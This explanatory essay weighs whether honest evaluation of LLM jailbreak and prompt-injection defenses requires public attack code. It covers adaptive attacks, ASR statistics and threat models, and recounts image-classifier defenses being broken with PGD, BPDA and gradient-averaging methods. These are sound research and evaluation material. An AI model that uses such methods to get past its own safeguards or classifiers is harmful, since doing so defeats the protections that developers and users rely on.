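# Public attack code and the honest evaluation of jailbreak defenses

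## The claim, the counterclaim and the terms they use

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that answers written requests. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as one for help making a weapon, but users keep finding wordings that get an answer anyway. Researchers who propose a defense against these wordings usually report how often attacks still succeed. Those figures can be badly wrong. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reported that attacks on its defended model succeeded about 2% of the time in a standard test. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) then reported that a stronger attack on the same defense, in the same setting, succeeded 96% of the time.

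The 2% was an honest count, since nearly all the attacks that came with the test did fail. The mistake was treating it as a forecast for attackers who would know what defense they faced. Chen and colleagues now write that their model "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks". People who work on these defenses disagree about how to keep such figures from misleading anyone. Some hold that strong attacks have to be public, so that any outsider can check a claimed figure and no defender has an excuse for skipping the check. Others reply that a limited circle of skilled testers is enough, and that publication would give criminals the same attacks.

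### Jailbreaks, defenses and attackers

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce what its developer has tried to make it refuse. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes the usual form, in which the attacker surrounds a forbidden request with additional text and the model answers a request it would otherwise have refused. A jailbreak is universal when the same additional text works across many different forbidden requests. Universal jailbreaks worry developers most because an attacker can find the text once and reuse it.

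The 2% figure concerns Meta-SecAlign, a defense against prompt injection, which is closely related to jailbreaking. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in data that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions rather than the user's. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. Chen and colleagues put jailbreaks outside their scope, but Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defenses, covering both kinds, because they see the same testing problem in both.

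A defense is anything added to a model or system to resist attacks. It can be extra training, as with Meta-SecAlign, or an instruction sent to the model with every request. It can also be a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Companies combine these defenses, so an attacker may have to get past several models with one input.

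Testers score a defense by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts, or of forbidden requests, on which an attack succeeds. If a model refuses a request 99 times and answers it on the hundredth, the ASR for that request is 1% when counted by attempts and 100% when counted by requests.

A static test uses a fixed list of attacks that were not made for the defense being tested. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against that particular defense. Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks as a loop in which the attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores them, keeps the better ones and uses the scores to propose more. Either a program or people can run the loop, and the study included a contest with more than 500 participants. Nasr and colleagues do not claim a fundamentally new attack, because existing ideas were enough when applied carefully and with a large budget.

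An attacker's options also depend on what the attacker can see. White-box attackers have the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift the output. Black-box attackers can only send inputs and see what the model returns. Nasr and colleagues further separate black-box attackers who also receive the model's numerical scores for its possible answers from those who receive only the final text. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, an announcement by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), presents an automated attack on safeguard classifiers that requires even less information, only whether the classifier blocked an input.

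Only someone with a model's weights can run a white-box attack program on it. If a company keeps its weights private, even an outsider with an excellent program has to develop the attack on another model and hope that it transfers.

### What "public attack code" can mean

The least that anyone can publish about an attack is that it worked. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5, US officials received reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it. By CNAS's account, the administration credited a "highly credible trusted partner", while Anthropic described a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" supported only by verbal evidence. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from the model, and Anthropic cut off public access altogether. The severity of the jailbreak remained in dispute, and outsiders could not settle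 it because they had nothing to run.

Describing an attack's method discloses more than announcing the attack. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, the paper behind the AISI announcement, Davies and colleagues (2026) explain the idea behind their attack and analyze it mathematically, but they leave out "significant algorithmic details" and release neither attack strings nor code. They checked whether the omissions made a difference by watching experienced research engineers try to implement the algorithm from the public paper, and concluded that implementing it takes substantial further research. According to UK AISI, a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the institute's help.

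Pseudocode lists an attack's steps in order, in a notation halfway between prose and a program. Readers still have to write the program and find settings that work, which takes considerable work for these attacks. Nasr and colleagues complain that existing automated attacks are slow, expensive and need extensive tuning. They note that one well-known gradient method takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a single short string.

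Runnable code removes most of that work. Anyone with the hardware can run it against a new defense and modify it if the defense blocks the attack. Some papers release only part of their code or data. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) provides its code to reviewers in an anonymous repository, with the results folder encrypted, and releases a library of templates in which placeholders replace the harmful requests. Judging by the paper's description, this redaction protects less than it seems to, because it removes the requests, which an attacker would supply anyway, and keeps the text that surrounds them.

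Turning a description of an attack into code may be getting faster. In *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), language-model agents read a published attack paper, write a runnable version of the attack, and check it against the paper until it covers every component. If such agents work well, anyone with a complete description can soon have the code, and researchers can withhold an attack only by deliberately leaving gaps in the paper, as Davies and colleagues did.

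JailbreakBench, a public benchmark for attacks and defenses, archives the working prompts that attacks produce. The reasons given in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) are a stable basis of comparison and faster research, "especially on the defense side". *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of jailbreaks over several turns of conversation, names the general framing strategies that succeeded but withholds the exact prompts, which researchers can request for replication.

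Attack code is more useful than published prompts for testing a defense. The prompts were tuned to an older target, so they give only a static test of any later defense, whereas code lets a tester search for new attacks. Prompts are more useful to someone who only wants a forbidden answer, because using one takes no skill. CNAS proposes rating jailbreaks partly by "diffusion", meaning how many people can obtain or reproduce them, and its diffusion scale ranks an openly published prompt above an openly published technique.

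With a hosted tool, the user types a request and somebody else runs the attack, so the user does not have to handle the prompt. An operator can also run such a service privately and publish only scores. MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, does roughly this. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) ran twelve known jailbreak attacks against eight models and published a grade for each model. They keep even the list of attacks private.

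### Three versions of the claim

The weak version of the claim is that defenders must test with the strongest public attacks. It puts the duty on whoever reports the figure and requires nobody to publish anything new. Many defenders don't do even this. Nasr and colleagues found that defenders commonly reuse a fixed set of old prompts or run a generic attack on a small budget without adapting it, which they consider worse than image-classifier testing a decade earlier. Known attacks can still be very effective. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, publicly available techniques. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the safety non-profit FAR.AI, the speaker recalls that his team broke one model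 in about ten minutes with a public attack it already knew, but took over seven hours to break a model released six months later.

The middle version moves the duty to the attackers, holding that authors who publish an attack should release the code. Nasr and colleagues come close to this in their ethics statement. They accept that others could misuse their algorithm, but argue that silence would be more dangerous, because without "public, capable evaluation tools" people will deploy defenses that only look robust. However, they say it is necessary to publish their "findings" and "methods", which need not include code. Academic venues push in the same direction for their own reasons. For its August 2026 security conference, USENIX, a computing research association, required authors to make their artifacts (code, data and the like) available during review, with a special appendix for those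 who could not.

Under the strong version, no robustness claim deserves credit until outsiders can attack the defense adaptively. This requires defenders to give outsiders access to the defense. Attack code alone is not enough, and in principle it is not necessary, since people also break defenses by hand. Nasr and colleagues advise academic defenders to open-source their defenses and give people an easy way to interact with them, but they do not call a claim worthless without such access.

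### The counterclaim

The opposing view is that a defense gets a fair test if capable evaluators attack it with the best methods available. On this view, giving thousands of strangers the same methods adds danger without making the test fairer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. The danger is greatest for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because no company can patch every copy after an attack is published.

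Maple and colleagues also argue that publishing a test can make it less reliable. Developers can train their models on published prompts and tune them to score well with a published judge, which raises scores without improving robustness. If that happens often, publication causes overclaims as well as correcting them. MLCommons withholds its prompts, templates, code and detailed configurations as much for this reason as for safety. Nobody can recall a publication, so the authors weighed each release by its worst realistic harm rather than its typical harm.

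Keeping attack code private does not require the public to take a developer's word. Maple and colleagues want verification to rest on stored evidence and independent review, with evaluators keeping the attacks, outputs and scoring records and opening them to authorized auditors under controlled conditions. So far one member organization has reviewed the MLCommons attack implementations. At least six weeks before publication, Davies and colleagues told the two companies whose systems they had broken. Both companies replicated the attack with AISI's help and began work on countermeasures, so the defenders who most needed the attack had it while the code stayed private. Davies and colleagues still published the idea, partly because they thought sophisticated attackers were probably exploring similar ones already. Large developers also have a standing channel for sharing such findings. The Frontier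 Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* includes jailbreaks among the flaws that member firms may report to one another.

Someone who holds this view can accept the weak version of the claim and would even extend it to attacks that are not public. The disagreement is over the duty to release code, and over whether "outsiders" in the strong version can mean a few vetted auditors.

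### What evidence would favor each side

The strongest evidence for public code would be cases in which a defense passed private expert testing and outsiders then broke it with public tools. The case for public code would also be stronger if overclaims became rarer in a field after strong attack code came out, or if people with the code could break defenses that equally skilled people with only the paper could not. Gaps in the private channels also support it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 vendors and found that 36% offered no way to report a flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that bounty programs require researchers to stay silent and that developers grade the severity of their own flaws.

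The case for private sharing would be stronger if closed groups of testers regularly found failures first, and if outsiders who checked later got similar figures. Proof that criminals use released attack code would also strengthen it. So would cases in which defenders overclaimed even though strong attacks were freely available, because the problem would then be a lack of effort rather than a lack of code. The successful attack on Meta-SecAlign by Nasr and colleagues seems to support this case, since it relied on existing ideas. But they also describe existing automated attacks as hard to use, and better public code might have reduced the work enough for the defense's developers to run such attacks themselves.

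Both sides' arguments would be weaker if breaking a defense depended more on skill than on code. On a subset of the scenarios that Nasr and colleagues studied, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded 100% of the time.

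## What a defense's survival of an attack can prove

### The best attack tried and the best attack possible

The two figures for Meta-SecAlign, 2% and 96%, do not contradict each other. Each is the success rate of particular attacks, whereas a claim of robustness is about the best attack that anyone could make under the rules. Write D for a defense, A for the set of all attacks that the rules allow, and S(a, D) for the attack success rate of an attack a against D. The worst case, W, is

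W(D) = the maximum of S(a, D) over every attack a in A.

No tester can run every attack. If T is the set that the tester did run, the measured rate, M, is

M(D) = the maximum of S(a, D) over every attack a in T.

Every attack in T is also in A, so the measured rate M(D) is a lower bound on the worst case W(D). Running more attacks can raise that bound. If every attack fails, the tester has learned only that W(D) is at least zero, which was already known.

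Testers can also understate W by combining their results incorrectly. Suppose one attack gets answers to half of the forbidden requests and a different attack gets answers to the other half. A tester who reports only the best single attack reports 50%, although an attacker using both would get answers to every request. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, therefore tell testers to check, for each example, whether any attack succeeded. Their guide concerns image classifiers, which attackers fool by slightly altering a picture until the classifier mislabels it. Much of the theory of testing defenses comes from that field.

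In ordinary machine learning, the error measured on a fresh test set is as likely to be too low as too high. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, point out that a test against an attacker can only underestimate the true risk. They call the gap between the true risk and the measured one (here W − M) the model's "obscurity" to the attack used. A low measured rate can therefore mean either that the defense has few weak points or that it has many that this attack cannot find. Some defenses, for instance, scramble the gradients that white-box attacks follow, so the attack stalls while the bad inputs remain. Nobody can compute the gap directly, but it is often easier to judge whether the test would have found a weakness if there had been one than whether a weakness exists.

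Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, so a critic needs only one working attack to refute the claim. Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that people can observe that a computer system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure. He concludes that no one can refute a claim that some measure is necessary for security, since that would take a system known to be secure without it.

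In its boldest form, the argument for public attack code holds that no evaluation is honest without it. This is hard to test, because a privately tested defense that hasn't been broken is not a counterexample, since someone may still break it later. A testable version is that overclaims are rarer where strong attack code is public. Claims about a single defense's robustness are also testable if they have limits. For example, one better attack could refute the claim that "no attack under these rules succeeds more than 2% of the time." *Guarantees in Security* (2024) recommends that all security claims develop through counterexamples, as the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos thought science and mathematics do.

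### What the attacker may know and spend

W is a maximum over A, so a defender can make W look small by making A small. The threat model defines A by stating the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. Carlini and colleagues hold that without a threat model, a defense's claim is either untestable or trivially false. They add that an attack outside the stated limits may be useful research but does not break the defense.

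Of the limits defenders place on an attacker, they are most tempted to set the limit on knowledge too tightly. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist writing on military ciphers, stated that a cipher system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without trouble. Only the key, which its users can change at will, should need protecting. A design is a poor secret because many people have to know it and nobody can replace it quickly once it leaks. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning and assume the attacker knows exactly how the defense works. They allow a small secret if the defender can easily generate a new one and the attacker cannot work it out by querying the system.

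Nasr and colleagues measured how much knowing about MELON, a defense against prompt injection, helps an attacker. MELON runs the model a second time with a substitute request that the attacker does not know, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions in both runs. Their search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defense and 95% of the time with it. Testing only without that knowledge would have understated the worst-case success rate by at least 19 percentage points.

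Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers have to assume that the enemy knows the design, but they need not publish it. The principle concerns the secrecy of defenses, not of attacks. A company can satisfy it by giving its full design to a closed group of testers, as Nasr and colleagues advise industry laboratories to do when hiring people to break their systems. Someone who wants attack code to stay private can therefore fully accept the principle.

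Defenders also often limit the attacker's effort. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues against this, since a defense that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues accept that some systems are safe because breaking them would take more computation than any existing technology can deliver, but they don't consider a defense safe if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in a day.

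Mathematical proof can get around the lower bound only in narrow cases. For some image classifiers, researchers can prove that no alteration below a certain size changes the label, but according to Carlini and colleagues, such proofs generally cover only a specific set of images. Attacks on language models have no such size limit. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe that a language model should never produce forbidden text, whatever the input, so any input could be an attack. They see little hope of principled defenses while the attack space is unbounded and "harmful" has no formal definition. Without proofs, researchers can only evaluate language model defenses by testing them.

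### How far a pass should move a reader

Passing a test never proves that a defense is robust, but it can be evidence of robustness, and harder tests give stronger evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that researchers propose 1,000 defenses, of which 100 are robust and pass every test. The other 900 are breakable.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 defenses are robust and the other 900 are breakable. If 80% of the breakable defenses pass a weak test, such as a list of old prompts, then 720 of them pass along with the 100 robust ones. A defense that passes therefore has a 100 in 820 chance of being robust, or about 12%, compared with 10% before the test. The reader has learned almost nothing, even though every figure in the defender's paper may be accurate.

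Now suppose only 10% of the breakable defenses pass a strong test. Then 90 breakable defenses pass along with the 100 robust ones, so the chance that a passing defense is robust is 100 in 190, or about 53%. In general, if p is the share of defenses that are robust and q is the share of breakable defenses that pass, the chance that a passing defense is robust is p / (p + (1 − p)q).

If the defender does not disclose the test, the reader does not know q. The chance of robustness after a pass could then be anywhere from 10% to 100%, so the reader cannot tell how much to update. A reader who guesses that the test was equally likely to be the weak one or the strong one gets about 20%, which is much closer to the figure for the weak test. That estimate depends on the reader's opinion of the defender, because the report gives no information about the test.

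Passing a second test adds evidence of robustness only if that test can catch breakable defenses the first one missed. If another strong test lets through 10% of the 90 breakable defenses that survived the first, 9 remain and the chance of robustness rises to about 92%. If the second attack is a close variant that fails for the same reason as the first, all 90 pass again and the chance stays at 53%. Carlini and colleagues warn against padding an evaluation with nearly identical attacks.

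Testers can estimate q. Carlini and colleagues advise running a new attack on defenses already known to be broken, and on models deliberately built with a flaw, to see whether it finds the weaknesses. They also advise checking that more effort brings no more success. If doubling the number of search steps raises the success rate, the tester stopped too early. An evaluator could publish these results without publishing the attack, and readers would learn far more from them than from the word "rigorous". The estimate would probably overstate the attack's ability to find flaws, though, because the weaknesses in defenses known to be broken are ones somebody has already managed to find.

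### What a count of failures covers

Some reports cite thousands of failed attempts as proof that a defense works. If an event has not happened in n independent tries, then with 95% confidence its rate is below about 3/n, a rule that *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The bound is the rate p at which n straight failures would have a 5% chance of occurring. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large. After 1,000 failed jailbreak attempts, the bound is about 0.3%.

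Even when the rule applies, the bound gives limited assurance. At a success rate of 0.3%, an attacker who makes another 1,000 attempts of the same kind has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Very large tests can also miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure in a system that fails once in a billion trials.

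More often the rule does not apply, because it covers only attempts drawn in the same way as the tested ones. If a thousand old prompts all fail, that is evidence only about other old prompts of that sort. An adaptive attacker searches for an input that works, and the rule puts no limit on what the search will find. The rule also requires the attempts to be independent. A thousand rewordings of ten templates are closer to ten attempts than to a thousand, and a single patch may have stopped them all.

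Medicine has the same difficulty with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool medical studies, gives the rule of three but also advises reviewers to check how thorough the detection methods were when a study reports zero events. For a jailbreak defense, this means checking how thorough T, the attacks tried, was, which can't be judged from n, however large it is.

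### Four things an honest evaluation needs

Honest evaluation has several requirements, which public code and private sharing meet to different degrees. The attacks should be close to the best available (strength), someone other than the defender should be able to confirm the score (verifiability), the defenses being compared should face equally difficult attacks (comparability), and other people should be able to obtain the same result later (reproducibility).

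Publishing attack code helps defenders run stronger tests but cannot guarantee strong ones. Most defenders could not write a strong attack from scratch, and public code gives them a start. However, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defenses using only well-known techniques, although almost all of the defenders had attempted adaptive tests. They concluded that the problem was the testing method and that nobody can automate an adaptive attack. Sharing attacks privately can allow tests that are at least as strong, since a closed group can use both public and unpublished attacks, but their strength depends on who is in the group.

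Verifying a break is much easier than verifying a survival, because anyone who can run the model can check whether an input succeeds. Before submitting their paper, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the defenders privately and offered them code or working examples. All of the defenders who replied acknowledged that the attacks worked, so the private exchange was enough to confirm the breaks. No comparable example can prove a survival. The attack may have failed because the defense is good or because somebody set the attack up wrongly, and Carlini and colleagues say that correctable errors very often explain such failures. A vetted auditor can look for the error in private, but everyone else then has to trust the auditor. Public code lets anyone look, including people the evaluator would never have thought to invite.

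Stronger attacks can make defenses harder to compare, because an adaptive attack is tailored to each defense, while a standard test treats them all alike. Nasr and colleagues followed each defense's original test protocol and warn that their scores do not rank the twelve defenses. A private evaluator can run the same set of attacks on many models as easily as a public benchmark can, as MLCommons does. Publishing the attack code also doesn't settle how to score the answers. Testers commonly use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a defense uses the same judge as its own filter, so it blocks everything the judge would count against it and scores perfectly.

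The clearest advantage of publishing attack code over sharing it privately is reproducibility, because private arrangements last only as long as the parties keep the files and answer requests. But reproducing a result also requires the defense to stay unchanged. Rando and colleagues note that many influential models are closed and that their developers update them silently, so a researcher who runs the same code a month later may be attacking a different system.

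People without private access to attack code can check a claim that a defense survived the attack only if the code is published. Sharing the code privately could make tests just as strong and results just as comparable, but it could verify the claim only for people who trust whoever checked it.

### When defenders train against the public test

The main objection in principle to public attacks is that defenders will train on them and score better without becoming more robust. MLCommons already acts on this concern. Carlini and colleagues call it dangerous to use the same attack for training and testing, even if it was the strongest known, because it probably stops being the strongest against a defense tuned to resist it. In the invented example, the strong test let 10% of breakable defenses pass. If defenders tune against it until 80% pass, it becomes equivalent to the weak test, and a defense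 that passes again has only a 12% chance of being robust. Readers who rely on the test's reputation would still put that chance at 53%.

Nasr and colleagues argue that a robust defense must survive public attacks, but that surviving them is never enough to prove robustness, and that defenders should not make beating those attacks their goal. The logic is right, since a defense that fails a known attack is certainly breakable. The advice is weaker as a remedy, because it asks for restraint from people whose papers and products benefit from good scores.

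The damage done by training against a public attack depends on what was published. A defender can memorize a fixed list of prompts, or come close. Code that runs a new search against each defense is harder to memorize, and training against it can bring real gains. In image classification, according to Nasr and colleagues, the training that gave meaningful robustness ran a new search for bad inputs at every step, and even then the gain held only for the kinds of alteration searched over. The objection is therefore stronger against publishing prompts than against publishing code.

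Once defenders have tuned a defense against a public attack, surviving that attack confirms very little, but failing against it still refutes a claim of robustness. To confirm robustness, a tester needs attacks that the defender has not trained on, which is the best argument for keeping some attacks private. Private attacks also lose their value with use, because an evaluator who tests a model through the developer's own service sends the developer every prompt. They therefore have to be easy to replace.

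## Outside re-tests of image-classifier defenses, 2017 to 2020

Outsiders re-tested defenses for image classifiers years before they did the same for jailbreak defenses. Three studies, from 2017, 2018 and 2020, ran new attacks on 32 published defenses and found nearly all of them weaker than their designers had reported. Each study also recorded how much of the defenders' code the testers could get, which helps readers judge whether honest testing depends on public code.

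### How an attacker alters an image

An adversarial example is a picture altered to fool a classifier, usually too slightly for a person to notice. Each pixel in a color picture has three color values from 0 to 255. Researchers commonly let the attacker raise or lower each value by up to 8, a limit they write as 8/255. Defenders report robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each one within the limit.

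The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses a loss, L(x, y), a number that grows as the classifier does worse on an image x whose correct label is y. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights. The attacker leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the image, one small step at a time:

new x = Proj( x + α · sign(∇L(x, y)) )

The attacker starts from a random point within the limit and computes the gradient ∇L(x, y), which gives how fast the loss would change if each color value rose. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, up or down, and the attacker moves every value that way by the same step α. Because the limit applies to each value separately, moving some values less than others gains nothing. Proj then brings any value that has gone past the limit back to it. With a step of 2 and a limit of 8, a value that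 starts at 100 and rises every time reaches 108 after four steps and stays there. The attacker repeats these steps, often from several starting points, until the classifier gives a wrong label or the attempts run out.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the main reason for treating PGD as a serious test. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and for each image the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, though they could not rule out that PGD had missed a few altered images with much higher loss.

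### When the gradient is useless

PGD works only if the gradient points toward images that the classifier gets wrong. Gradient masking disrupts the gradient without correcting those mistakes. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of an undefended classifier whose output scores are rounded very finely. A tiny change to the image no longer changes the rounded scores, so the gradient is zero or undefined and PGD has no direction to follow. The classifier still mislabels essentially the same images. An attacker can find them by removing the rounding step, or by estimating the gradient from differences in the scores of nearby images.

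Testers can look for gradient masking without knowing its cause. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner list several symptoms, including a one-step attack that beats a many-step attack, a black-box attack that beats a white-box attack, and an attack that sometimes fails even with no limit on how much it can change the image. If any of these appears, masking is probably blocking the attack.

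Tramèr and colleagues also tested a defense that combined several networks using error-correcting codes. Its own paper had reported a symptom of this kind, nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could move every color value by half of the full range, which is enough to turn any picture a uniform gray. Its designers argued that the way accuracy fell as the limit grew was evidence against masking. Tramèr and colleagues read the code and found a sequence of logarithms that made the gradient numerically unstable. After they removed it and improved the attack, accuracy with a limit of about 8/255 fell from the reported 57% to under 5%.

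### Ten detectors in 2017

By 2017 no defense had managed to label adversarial examples correctly, so researchers had begun trying to detect and reject them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested the ten detection methods in the first seven papers to propose them, each against up to three attackers. The first attacker did not know that a detector was present. The second knew everything about the detector, including its weights. The third knew how the defender had trained the detector, but had to build a copy from different data and find images that fooled the copy and would hopefully also fool the original.

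They used an attack of their own that looks for the smallest change producing a chosen wrong label. It minimizes

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

where x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, ℓ falls as the classifier moves toward the wrong label, and c sets the balance between the two terms. Against each detector they designed a new objective that also took account of detection. The attack has no fixed limit, so a good defense is one that forces the attacker to make larger changes.

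Even against an attacker who knew nothing of the detector, six of the ten methods were much less effective than their designers had believed. One detector caught 99% of the images made with simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, it caught 81% and rejected 28% of ordinary images. Against an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, five methods added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. One method seemed to work on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because the borders of its images are almost always blank and the attacks had left faint marks there. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, the method detected no difference between attacked and ordinary images.

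The strongest detector classified each image many times with parts of the network randomly switched off, and rejected images on which the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack failed because the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. They found that their objective mixed quantities of very different sizes, rewrote it, and succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, a skilled outside team would have confirmed a false claim. On CIFAR-10, the attack needed changes about five times larger than before, though people still could not see them. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only method they had not completely broken.

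The defenders had not released code for seven of the ten methods, even after Carlini and Wagner contacted them, so the two wrote their own versions and put the code for their experiments online. A rebuilt defense may be worse than the original. The detector whose score fell from 99% to 81% was very hard to train, and the best version they could produce scored 81%. However, that version matched the original's score against simple attacks, so a bad copy is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

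Combining weak detectors didn't help much either. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested three combinations and defeated each one with attacks made for it, which needed only small changes to the images.

### Nine conference papers in 2018

For their 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues chose defenses by a stricter rule. They took every defense accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, whose paper claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, which gave them nine papers. One paper proposed a way to study adversarial examples rather than a defense, but it also argued that attackers would find the method hard to evade. Athalye and colleagues had full access to each network and its defense, except for the outcome of any random choices made while it ran, and kept to the limits that each paper had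 set.

Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the nine defenses relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that follows from how the defense is built. They broke six of the seven completely, though two of those kept 5% and 9% accuracy, and broke the other partly. They found three ways a defense can spoil the gradient, and each needed a different response.

**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because some operation in the defense has no usable slope. One defense replaced each color value with a row of ones and zeros, filled to a mark like a thermometer. Its designers reported 50% accuracy at 8/255 for the encoding alone. Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which runs the image through the network, and a backward pass, which works out how each color value affected the loss. The testers kept the real encoding in the forward pass and used a smooth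 function of nearly the same shape in the backward pass, a method they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The resulting gradient was slightly wrong but good enough to bring accuracy to 0%.

**Stochastic gradients** come from defenses that act at random. One defense resized each picture to a random size and padded it to a random position, so a gradient computed for one random draw did not reliably help an attack on the next. Its designers attacked it using a small fixed set of draws, which left 32.8% accuracy, and called a broader attack "computationally impossible". The testers used Expectation over Transformation, which averages the gradient over fresh random draws at every step. Accuracy fell to 0.0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten of ten trials.

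**Vanishing and exploding gradients** arise when a defense runs a long series of calculations to clean up the image before classifying it. The gradient has to pass back through all of them, and it can shrink to almost nothing or grow too large to use. The testers avoided computing a gradient through the clean-up step by searching over a different set of variables, chosen so that the step would leave the resulting image unchanged.

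The partly broken defense, Defense-GAN, belongs to this last group. It replaces each picture with the closest one that an image-generating network can produce. The testers found pictures from the network that the classifier mislabeled. These would have defeated a perfect version of the defense, but the actual replacement step was imprecise and changed them enough to make the attack fail. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time. Some of the defense's remaining strength therefore came from its own inaccuracy, which a better attack might get around.

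When the study appeared, complete source code was available for four of the nine papers. Three of those four were among the seven broken defenses, so the testers broke four defenses without complete code from the defenders. The testers published their own versions of the defenses along with the attacks.

### Training against the attack

The two defenses that kept their claimed accuracy both used adversarial training, which trains a classifier on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues state the aim as

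minimize over θ: the average of [ maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the model's weights and δ for any change to the image within the limit. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's. For each batch of training images, they run PGD against the current weights to find bad versions of those images, then adjust the weights to lower the loss on them.

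The strength of the attack used in training matters a great deal. When Mądry and colleagues trained with a one-step attack at large limits, the network learned to handle only the narrow set of images this attack produced and had no resistance to PGD. With seven PGD steps in training, their CIFAR-10 model scored 45.8% against a 20-step attack at a limit of 8. It labeled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same network with ordinary training. They released their code and invited others to attack the models.

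Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under attack for this defense and could not refute its designers' claims. They noted that the designers had already run all the checks for masking that they recommend. The second defense that held up was a variant that prepared some of its adversarial examples on an earlier model. Its designers claimed only about 16% accuracy at half the usual limit on changes to the image, where the method of Mądry and colleagues scored over 70%. Their claim held up partly because they had tested the defense with a strong attack and reported a modest result.

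Adding another defense to adversarial training sometimes made a model less robust. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack. The re-test found 30%, compared with about 50% for adversarial training alone. The attack used in training was too weak to find the worst images for the combined system, so the model had not learned to resist them.

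### Thirteen defenses in 2020

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defenses whose designers tried adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked their thirteen defenses from three leading conferences, choosing each to illustrate a distinct idea. Twelve protected image classifiers and one protected speech recognition. All were presented as robust to white-box attacks, and the team reported on every defense it initially selected.

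The thirteen fell short of their claims by very different amounts. The table gives four of the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Defense | Reported robust accuracy | Re-test by Tramèr and colleagues | Problem with the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | No attack that estimated the slope by querying the model directly |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% | Averaged the results of weak attacks instead of averaging gradients |
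| ME-Net, with adversarial training | about 50% | 32% | Did not average gradients over the defense's random choices |
| Adversarially trained detectors, used as a classifier | 55% | 37% | Pursued an objective that could rise without fooling the classifier |

Without Mixup inference, the same base model had scored 42.5%, so the defense added almost nothing. ME-Net made adversarial training less effective, since the same type of network reached over 40% with adversarial training alone. The adversarially trained detectors kept much of their robustness, and Tramèr and colleagues had at first expected them to survive. They add that some ideas behind the broken defenses may still have merit.

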